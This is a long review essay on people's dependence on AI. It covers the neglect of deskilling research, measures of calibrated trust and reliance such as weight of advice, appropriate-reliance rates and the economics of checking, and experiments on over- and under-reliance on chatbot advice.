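In *Brainrot*, published in May 2026, Chalkidis and Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen tried to measure the neglect directly. They first collected developers' technical reports, system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model) and a few blog posts on about 30 versions, from 2022 to 2025, of seven model series: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. They searched the text for keywords on each topic, then read the matching passages to check that the words had the relevant sense. Discussion of a threat counted even if the developer did nothing about it.

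Developers wrote about discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and about violent, sexual and illegal content soon after. They also wrote a good deal about factual errors, and in the last two years they gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons. They wrote much less about deskilling and addiction than about any of these topics.

In the second part, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched only the titles and abstracts of papers at the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and at those of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety, and ten were about threats to cognition and mental health. They found no papers on deskilling in any year and only two on addiction, one from 2023. They found similar trends at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes critical work on AI.

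They propose five connected causes:

- **Regulation.** Companies give priority to risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination and illegal content.
- **Commercial interest.** Fewer false or offensive replies make a product easier to sell, whereas encouraging people to use it less costs money.
- **Visibility.** A slur is there on the page, but a fading skill is hard to identify early on.
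- **Easy progress.** Researchers and companies prefer problems with ready-made data and quick results. Dependence would require following a user through many conversations.
- **Industry influence on universities.** Companies have the money, computing power and staff, so academics tend to follow their agenda.

The keyword search is the weakest part of the study. Its published list for addiction includes "over-reliance" with a hyphen, so a paper that spells it "overreliance", as Ibrahim and colleagues do, would not match on that word. The list also includes "dependence", which has an unrelated meaning in statistics. Chalkidis and Søgaard used narrower terms for the conference papers, because there were too many to check by hand, and they present the results as general trends. But the gap would remain large even if the search had missed nine out of ten relevant papers. The true figure would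 then be 100, which is still less than 5% of the number of safety papers.

Where they searched matters more, because they left out CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, where researchers are most likely to present work on how people use AI. One of the studies they cite as evidence of weaker critical thinking appeared there in 2025. The count therefore supports a claim about technical AI research but is weak evidence about research as a whole. The developer documents they used are also becoming outdated. The newest one from OpenAI dates from August 2025, and the company has since added emotional reliance to its routine safety tests.

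Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception. Visibility and easy progress seem the most convincing, since they would apply even to a developer with the best intentions. Industry influence is harder to reconcile with the similar pattern at FAccT. The role of regulation can at least be tested. In 2026, China announced rules for human-like AI services that include limits on usage time. If regulation drives attention, Chinese developers should soon be writing more about dependence than American ones.

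### What experts and newspapers worry about

Saeri and colleagues' results differ on how much attention the subject gets. Between September and November 2025, they ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. One of the 24 risks in the study was "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers emotional and material dependence as well as misplaced trust in emergencies.

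Overreliance ranked eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by expected severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 111 of the 272 said this of overreliance.

The severity scale probably affected the ranking too. It covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and damage to democracy, but not lost skills or dependence. An expert who expected a generation of doctors to lose the ability to diagnose unaided would have had to express that as deaths or financial losses within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, and that the scale may not fully capture the experts' concerns. The 20th place is therefore weak evidence that dependence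 is a minor risk. The eighth place is better evidence that specialists have noticed it, although people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry more than their colleagues.

The press has covered dependence on AI. *Computer Weekly* and the German site *heise online* both highlighted the International AI Safety Report's warning that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite coverage in the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the BBC, and a March 2026 *Business Insider* article called "The Great AI Deskilling has begun". Many people worry about dependence, but few of those who build AI systems have published measurements of it.

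### Writing and calculators

People may object that they have heard these worries before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written about 2,400 years ago, Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that writing would make people forgetful, because they would rely on marks outside themselves instead of remembering, and that they would seem wise without being wise. Teachers and parents later gave similar warnings about calculators.

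Thamus was probably right that writing would weaken memory. Few people today can recite poems as long as those that performers once knew by heart. But he badly underestimated the benefits of writing, and hardly anyone would now give it up to get that skill back. That part of the comparison applies to AI too. Losing a skill can be worthwhile if people gain enough in return, so evidence that they have lost one isn't enough to show whether they are worse off.

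Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool can become part of a person's mind if the person integrates it reliably. On that view, testing people without their tools is unfair, a little like testing them after a blow to the head. But the argument depends on the tool being reliable. Unlike a notebook kept in a pocket, a language model is not guaranteed to stay available or to give the same answer tomorrow as it does today.

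The calculator comparison also holds only under certain conditions. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues add that calculators are highly reliable, that they replace one narrow skill, and that errors usually have minor consequences. Language models can take over reasoning, writing and judgment at once, and they are not yet reliably correct across those areas.

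The point about reliability weakens as models improve, so the case for concern shouldn't rest on it. The point about breadth does not depend on accuracy. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a €900 bill for two coffees must be wrong, but a person who has lost the habit of weighing evidence has no similar way to catch a bad argument, whether it comes from a model or a politician.

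That is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that people are losing the habit. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* points out that surveys linking heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking can't establish a decline, because people answer them only once. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Thamus offered no evidence for his prediction that writing would make people forgetful. Anyone who believes that AI is different needs tests of what people can do unaided, before and after they start using it.

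## Calibrated trust and how it is measured

Users decide many times a day whether to accept an AI system's answer, while finding out what they can still do unaided takes months. Researchers usually judge users' decisions by whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. This standard comes from research on industrial automation and is harder to apply to more open-ended tasks.

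### How trust can match a system's ability

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Suppose a translation program translates 80 out of 100 sentences correctly. Someone who expects 95 correct sentences overtrusts it, and someone who expects 50 distrusts it.

"Resolution" is how much a user's trust changes when a system's ability changes. Suppose one program gets 60% of sentences right and another gets 95%, and a user guesses 75% and 80%. Her guesses are right on average, since both pairs average 77.5%. But her resolution is poor, because her guesses differ by only 5 points while the programs differ by 35, and she will probably give the weaker program far too much work.

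Trust can also vary in specificity. A user whose trust has high functional specificity trusts a program with weather reports but not with contracts. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it drops in the week after an update starts garbling place names. Chatbots make functional specificity hard because the same text box takes questions about tax law, recipes and grief. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this breadth can create the illusion that a chatbot is competent at everything.

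People can base their trust on a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these can be fragile. Few users can inspect how a language model works, so most have to judge it by its performance, and they see only a small part of that.

### Trust for the right reason

A person can trust a system the right amount by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the system can do would change how much the person trusts it.

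For example, a user might trust a model because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But if the developer put a much worse model behind the same interface, the user would trust it just as much.

This suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Ordinary users can't run this test, but model updates are similar because they change a system's ability, often without changing its appearance. If an office's trust hasn't changed six months after a large update, it probably rests on something other than performance.

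Jacovi and colleagues also require people to state what they trust the system to do, which they call the contract. If the contract is that the model is correct, then on their account trusting it means being able to tell which cases it is likely to get right. For example, a credit-scoring model might be right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, which makes it right half the time overall if the groups are the same size (the figures are invented). The model is useless to a loan officer who knows only the overall figure, but one who knows the pattern can rely on it for salaried applicants.

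### Weight of advice

Because trust is an attitude, many experiments measure reliance instead. In a common design from the psychology of advice, a person makes an estimate, sees some advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose an estate agent values a flat at €100,000, valuation software estimates €140,000, and she settles on €130,000. She has moved €30,000 of a possible €40,000 towards the software's estimate, so the weight she gave it is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the software, 0.5 if she had split the difference, and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

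*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) uses this formula, which would give −0.25 if the agent reacted against the software and lowered the estimate to 90. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) ignores the direction of movement, so it would score that reaction as 0.25, the same as a cautious increase to 110. Both versions fail when the first estimate equals the advice, because they then divide by zero.

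The weight also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. The agent gave the software's advice exactly the right weight if the flat sells for 130, but she should have ignored it if the flat sells for 100.

A subtler problem is that experience with a model can change people's first guesses. The 2018 paper describes a pilot in which people priced a series of New York apartments, guessing each price before seeing a model's prediction. Those shown a simple, transparent model began to make first guesses that were closer to the predictions they had not yet seen. The researchers suspected that people had learned how the model calculated prices, so in the main experiment they collected every first guess before introducing the model. That is impossible with a real estate agent who has used valuation software for five years. Her first guess may already include what she learned from the software,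 and the formula would count that part as her own judgment.

Measuring reliance on one product at a time can also mislead. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a company's AI had a weight of 0.65 in people's final forecasts when it was the only adviser. When people also saw a recommendation from a personal AI, the company's AI had a weight of 0.37, the personal AI 0.28, and the person's first forecast 0.35. A company that tracked only its own system would see reliance fall by almost half, even though the combined weight of the two AI systems was still 0.65.

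### Appropriate reliance as two rates

Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. For decisions with a right and a wrong answer, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two rates. The person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and decides again. The paper excludes cases where the first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. The rates are, among the remaining cases, how often the person switches when only the AI was right and how often they keep their first decision when only they were right.

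Suppose Ines screens insurance claims for fraud and disagrees with the AI on 50 of them. Her colleague Tom disagrees with it on the same 50 claims but always accepts the AI's answer.

| | Cases | Ines ends up right | Ines's rate | Tom ends up right | Tom's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI was right | 40 | 36 | 0.9 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Only the person was right | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| All disagreements | 50 | 39 | 0.78 | 40 | 0.80 |

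The bottom row shows accuracy with initial disagreement, a measure that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines. Ines's score looks respectable but doesn't show that she gave up seven of her ten good answers. Tom's looks even better, although he switched to the AI's answer every time. The AI was right in four out of five disagreements, so the score mostly reflects how willing people are to switch.

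The average can also change while the person's habits stay the same. If an upgrade made the AI right in 48 of 50 disagreements and Ines kept the same habits, her average would rise from 0.78 to about 0.88. In real experiments, too, the average can rise without the second rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points without helping people override wrong advice.

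The second rate is harder to measure because it rests on fewer cases. If Ines had held firm once more, hers would be 0.4 instead of 0.3. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem in a study where people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their model was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews so that it misjudged half of them. That gave them enough errors to study, but it also meant that people saw a much worse adviser than the model really was.

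#### Relying too much or too little

It is hard to say whether Ines relies too much on the AI. She wrongly accepted its advice seven times and wrongly rejected it four times, which suggests overreliance. But she would have got one more case right by always following it, which suggests underreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to such contradictions, because it mixes how often people follow an AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

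They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. If the claims contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI 40 times. Ines followed it 43 times, so she relies on it slightly too much. Someone who had to follow it 43 times but chose the cases perfectly would still get 47 right, so only three of Ines's eleven errors come from following the AI too often. The other eight come from following it in the wrong cases. Telling Ines how accurate the AI is might help with the first three errors, but to avoid the other eight she would need a better display of the evidence or more reason to study it.

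Suppose instead that nothing in the claims distinguishes the AI's good advice from its bad advice. The ideal decision-maker would then follow it all 50 times, so Ines relies on it too little. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, and an employer who wants to correct it must first find out what she could have known.

### Measuring reliance in conversation

These measures need a person's initial judgment, a distinct piece of advice and a known right answer. All three may be missing when someone spends an evening asking a chatbot whether to move closer to an ageing parent. People often open a chatbot because they don't yet have a view, and the replies then shape which options they consider.

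Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a choice between A and B. A model might argue for both, decline to choose, or recommend A for several reasons. A user might accept the reasons and still pick B, and it is unclear whether that user relied on the model. Researchers could count how many of the model's words or suggestions the user adopts, or record whether the user opens its sources. These methods measure how much of the output people used, but a user can copy 200 harmless words and be misled by a single word that changed how they saw the problem.

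Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, look for signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity. They planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who accepted more of the errors tended to skip the task description, paste whole sections and return repeatedly to the chatbot's replies. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the error.

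An interface could use such signs to intervene before a person submits the work. But the study doesn't show that the habits caused the mistakes. Participants also had instructions to use the chatbot and time limits that made help necessary, so they may have been less careful than people working freely.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, finds that few researchers have studied how reliance develops over time. Twenty of the experiments used laypeople or online workers instead of specialists.

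### When checking is worth it

Even perfectly calibrated trust doesn't settle whether to check a particular answer, because that also depends on what an error and a check would cost. Suppose an office uses AI to enter invoices, and 2% of the entries are wrong. An error that gets through costs €500. A clerk who checks an entry has a 60% chance of catching an error, and the check takes €4 of the clerk's time. On average a check saves 0.02 × €500 × 0.6, or €6, so it pays. In general, checking pays when:

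error rate × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

With these costs, the break-even error rate is 4 ÷ (500 × 0.6), or about 1.3%. If an upgrade cut errors to 1%, a €4 check would save only €3 on average, and the office should stop checking. It should also stop if the clerk's chance of catching an error fell below 40%, which could happen if the clerk lost skill.

The rule works much better with a separate error rate for each type of case than with one overall rate. Suppose 80 invoices in 100 are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 20 are unusual, with a rate of 8%. The overall rate is still 2%, but checking a routine invoice saves an average of €1.50, while checking an unusual one saves €24. After paying for the clerk's time, the office gains €200 per hundred invoices if it checks them all and €400 if it checks only the unusual ones.

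People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes evidence that they weigh mental effort against its benefits, and so take more care over an email to their boss than over judging the mood of a tweet. But they may count only their own losses. A clerk who bears none of the €500 loss has little reason to spend time on the check. The rule leaves out that checking also gives the clerk practice and the office current information about the error rate. An office that stopped checking couldn't tell if the rate had risen from 1% to 3%, so it should keep checking a small random sample even when an individual check isn't worth the time.

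### What a clean record can show

Most users can estimate a system's error rate only from their own experience. If a system fails at rate *p* and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n*.

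After 300 uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A system that fails once in a hundred uses would still get through 300 without a failure about one time in twenty, and a somewhat more reliable system would do so more often. Users may therefore take 300 successes as proof of reliability when the true failure rate could still be high enough to cause alarm in a pharmacy.

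The invoice office could stop checking once the upper bound on the error rate fell to 1.3%, which would take about 225 entries without an error. If an error cost €50,000 instead of €500, it would take about 22,500 such entries, or four and a half years for a clerk who handles 5,000 invoices a year. A hundred clerks who pooled their records would need only 225 entries each, so organisations can learn about rare failures that their members can't learn about alone.

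All of this assumes that people notice failures. If the clerk catches only 60% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 seemingly clean entries is about 1.7%. Repeating similar tasks adds little evidence, since 300 invoices from one supplier are closer to one test than to 300. Jacovi and colleagues similarly treat past performance as evidence only if the past cases resemble future ones, conditions have not shifted much, and the score measures what the user cares about.

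A model update can break the second condition. If the new model handles invoices as the old one did, the record still counts, but the clerk can't know that in advance, so the cautious course is to count again from zero. With an update every three months, the clerk would never get beyond about 1,250 uses of any one model, and experience alone could never put the bound below 0.24%. Rerunning a large set of old invoices after each update would rebuild much of the evidence in a day.

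### Calibration debt

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. In their account, the gap grows when fluent answers, speed and convenience replace verification. Each satisfactory use makes people a little more willing to rely on the system, while severe failures may be too rare to correct them, so the gap may go unnoticed until an error matters.

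If a system fails badly once in 1,000 uses on average, about 74% of people who have used it 300 times will never have seen it fail badly. Their confidence in it understandably grows, and telling them to learn from experience won't help, because their experience includes no such failures.

As remedies, Kasneci and Kasneci propose that systems used for important decisions link factual claims to sources and display uncertainty in a structured form. They also propose requiring people to justify decisions in their own words and adding steps that make them stop and think before high-impact actions. Under the checking rule, these steps should probably be kept for cases where they are worth the effort, because people who had to justify every routine invoice would soon give stock answers.

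The concept has no agreed unit, and the curve Kasneci and Kasneci draw is a sketch without data. But an organisation could estimate its own debt. Suppose the invoice clerks should check all 20 unusual invoices in every hundred but have gradually come to check only five. Each of the 15 skipped checks would have saved €24 and cost €4, so the office loses €300 per hundred invoices on average. Even if the clerks' habits stay the same, the debt can shrink if the model improves or grow if an update makes it worse.

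### Whether trust is the right goal

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions it doesn't fit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail, with fog on both paths and a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Asking whether the hiker trusted the tool to the right degree misses most of what went wrong.

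The argument relies on a distinction from decision theory. In a "small-world" problem, people know the options and the possible outcomes, and could in principle learn the probabilities. In a "large-world" problem, they don't know all the outcomes and may not be sure of their own goals. Calibration requires a fixed correct answer to compare the AI's output with, and large-world decisions often have none. An AI system may also change what a person wants, and with it the standard they use to judge its advice. For example, someone who has talked to a chatbot about their career every week for a year may judge its advice by an idea of success they picked up from it.

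Benk and Sokol argue that following a recommendation is only one way to cope with uncertainty. A hiker caught in fog could also wait for it to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. They distinguish three tasks: working out what the decision is about, choosing how to decide, and choosing an option. They want AI systems to help with all three, whereas studies of calibration mostly have people accept or reject a single recommendation.

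Better mathematics, such as that of Guo and colleagues, doesn't seem to be enough to calibrate trust. Benk and Sokol argue that this framework assumes known payoffs and a well-defined problem, which large-world decisions lack. For example, Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker can find the best response to Ines's claims, but can't determine for the hiker whether speed matters more than shelter.

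A stronger reply uses Lee and See's idea of specificity. The hiker could have trusted the tool to compare distances but not to choose a safe route. Jacovi and colleagues' demand for an explicit contract leads to the same advice. On this view, the hiker's trust was badly specified, and better calibration would have helped. But it would not have prompted the hiker to ask about trees, so the reply answers only part of the objection.

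The critique also has practical weaknesses. Benk and Sokol concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success, however good the reasoning behind it, and they offer no replacement for the measures they criticise. They still accept trust calibration for well-defined problems, which many large decisions contain. For someone deciding whether to emigrate, calibration is a good standard for the question of what a visa costs but a poor one for the decision itself.

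### Calibrated trust and deep dependence

Calibration does not measure dependence, so people whose trust in a system is perfectly calibrated can still be deeply dependent on it. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses software that calculates children's doses correctly 99.9% of the time. The pharmacists know this figure, trust the software accordingly and check its results when doing so is worthwhile. If the supplier withdrew the software, they could work out only a third of the doses in time.

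Low trust doesn't protect people from dependence either. A firm may know that its scheduling software gets the schedule badly wrong one week in ten, and trust it no more than that record warrants, but still depend on it because nobody left at the firm can draw up a rota by hand.

The standard measures start to fail as dependence deepens. Weight of advice requires a first estimate, and the two rates require cases in which only the person was right. Suppose that after ten years Ines can no longer judge a claim by herself. She will have no first estimate worth recording and no correct answers of her own to keep, so the rate at which she holds firm will be undefined.

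## Whether people adjust their trust in practice

People whose trust is well calibrated should follow an AI system more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by deciding in advance which of the system's answers will be wrong and counting how many people accept them. Many of these experiments don't record what people thought before they saw the advice, so researchers can't use them to calculate the two rates Schemmer and colleagues proposed.

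### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong one to the rest, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot used it on just over half the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

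Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as arithmetic, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The 80% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. People working alone got only 46% of the questions right. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, people with access to it got 31.5% right, including those who didn't ask it. If those who didn't ask did as well as people working alone, those who asked got about 19% right. So for every 100 times that people received a wrong answer from the chatbot, they gave that answer about 80 times, but they would have been right without the chatbot in only about 27 of those cases.

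Access to the chatbot also improved accuracy overall, even though half its answers were wrong. Accuracy rose to 71% on questions where the chatbot was set to be right, so people with access averaged about 51% overall, five points more than people alone. Their confidence rose more, from 65% to 77%, and it wasn't noticeably lower among people who were given wrong answers on more questions.

A further experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Another paid some participants for right answers and told them after each question whether they had got it right.

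| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The last column shows how well people distinguished good advice from bad. The negative figure may be due to chance, but people clearly did best with payment and feedback, which made them reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so their results don't show which mattered more.

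Even with payment and feedback, people's accuracy was 64% without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was set to give wrong advice, a loss of about 19 points. Without payment and feedback, the loss was about 12 points. As in ChatBench, people who do better alone can lose more because they start with more right answers.

The averages also hide large differences between people. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether it was set to give correct answers. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers.

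Shaw and Nave also infer "surrender" from people's final answers. They count it whenever someone asked the chatbot, received a wrong answer and gave that answer, even if the person worked through the problem and made the same mistake. The experiments show that people often end up with the AI's wrong answer, but not how much they thought before answering.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer.

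The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants could ask it the questions live. In the others, they saw its stored answers.

The following three results come from different groups of participants. In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask it. In the third experiment, confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the groups whose answers did not affect their pay.

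The fall in accuracy depends heavily on the choice of questions, because anyone who copies a system that gets every question wrong will score zero. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got these questions right, except the hardest one, so access to one of them might have raised accuracy. The result still shows that people gave up correct answers, because those with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right.

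Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" responses can't be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that. In some groups, they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, participants who had AI and were playing for money rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. If they really believed that, they were right to answer, and their mistake was overrating the AI's answers.

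Marcoccia and colleagues suggest instead that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough. They acknowledge that people may simply trust the AI, and that their data can't separate these explanations. Telling people the AI's true error rate should help if they expect too much of it, but may do little if fluency itself makes them stop thinking.

Money changed people's behaviour a little. When every question included a reminder of the payments, participants asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. At the rates in that experiment, a participant playing for money would lose about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and about 4 cents without it.

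### When agreement adds nothing

AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, then sees a shadow on a scan and raises the chance to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI system also starts at 50%, uses the same shadow and reports 80%. If the doctor treats this as independent support, she multiplies her odds by 4, gets 16 to 1 and becomes 94% sure. She should have stayed at 80%, because the AI used only evidence she had already counted.

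This mistake is called correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when it makes people less accurate. Later that year, the same group extended the theory and applied it to data in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

In the later model, a person who completely neglects correlation adds up the evidence like this:

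combined evidence = own evidence + *β* × AI's evidence

Evidence is measured in log-odds, and *β* is the person's trust in the AI, with 1 meaning no discount. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Access to the AI makes the person less accurate if two conditions hold:

- *λ* is greater than 1 − *β*/2.
- The AI has less than (*β* + 2*λ* − 2)/*β* times as much evidence as the person.

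Suppose *β* is 1 and *λ* is 0.9. The first condition holds, and the threshold in the second condition is 0.8. An AI with 70% as much evidence as the person would do harm, and one with as much evidence as the person would help. If the AI had more than about 107% as much evidence as the person, it would do better alone. If the person gave the AI's evidence only half weight, the threshold for harm would fall to 0.6, so some distrust protects people who double-count.

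The loss of accuracy is small, however. By the same formulas, someone who is right 76% of the time alone would fall to about 75% at worst with this overlap and full trust. The doctor's jump in confidence from 80% to 94% is more worrying, because a doctor who is 94% sure may not order another test.

Kong and colleagues then fitted their model to ChatBench, using workers who had answered each question before consulting the chatbot. They estimated that the workers' evidence overlapped with the chatbot's by only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there was little to double-count. The data ruled out workers ignoring the overlap completely, but couldn't show how far they partly ignored it. ChatBench is therefore little guide to how often agreement misleads people in work such as radiology, where doctor and software look at the same image.

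### Trusting AI too little

The clearest result from the ChatBench data was that workers trusted the AI too little. They gave its evidence only about 29% of the weight an ideal reasoner would. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%.

The same kind of rule would have lowered accuracy with Llama by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues explain that the rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on the question, while workers could also read the model's reasoning. With a weaker model, reading the reasoning helped accuracy more than better-calibrated trust would have.

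The comparison with an ideal reasoner is also a little unfair to the workers. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by running each model up to 50 times on every question. Workers had only a conversation with an unnamed chatbot to go on, so they had good reason to be cautious.

But experts also neglect useful advice. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes two experiments in which people gave too little weight to AI. Users of a fact-checking tool mostly overrated their own information, while more than 225 radiologists underestimated the AI's accuracy.

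People may also avoid an AI system altogether. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, however, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people favoured an algorithm's judgment over a human's in structured tasks.

A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants helps explain why these results differ. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no*, people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than a human and don't think the task needs personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer a human, even if the AI performs better. Puzzles and film trivia meet both conditions, so the experiments that use them may overstate how readily the same people would follow an AI's advice about their own cancer treatment.

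People may also be more likely to accept AI advice when they have no opinion of their own to defend. ChatBench's workers had just written down an answer, and radiologists can read a scan themselves, but few people remember what colour the turtle in *Momo* was. If opinions do have this effect, a person who stopped forming them on a subject would gradually lose a reason to resist the AI.

### Explanations and warnings

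Explanations from AI systems, often proposed as a way to help people spot bad reasoning, don't appear to reduce overreliance and increased it in some studies, Amin and colleagues report in their review of earlier work. In a more recent experiment, people reviewing proposals for innovations deferred more often to the AI's wrong decisions when it gave reasons, according to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*.

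This is not very surprising, because a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. A chatbot might explain that the ball costs ten cents because $1.10 minus $1.00 is ten cents. The subtraction is correct, so a reader will catch the mistake only by working out that the bat would then cost 90 cents more than the ball, not the required dollar. Explanations help when checking them is easier than solving the problem, but only if the reader checks them.

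Developers could also tell people where a system fails. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who didn't need medical training to take part. Each participant saw an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction.

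Before the task, one group received basic information without examples, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. This group's ratings differed from the basic-information group's, but not consistently across the measures.

The cases people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance. Introductory information about the system's limits explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that the match improved over the 15 cases. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the trial can't show whether learning about the limits would have made them reject good advice.

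The trial doesn't test the effect of stating uncertainty either, because every participant saw the reliability score. In Life Science Network's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Kong and colleagues' MIT group proposes a more targeted approach, in which software shows a radiologist how uncertain its output is when she is likely to take its agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. That could help with correlation neglect, but the software would first have to predict when she is wrong.

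Bo, Wan and Anderson tested changes to a language model's advice, such as adding a disclaimer or highlighting uncertainty, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test or estimated quantities in images, first alone and then with the model's advice. The changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

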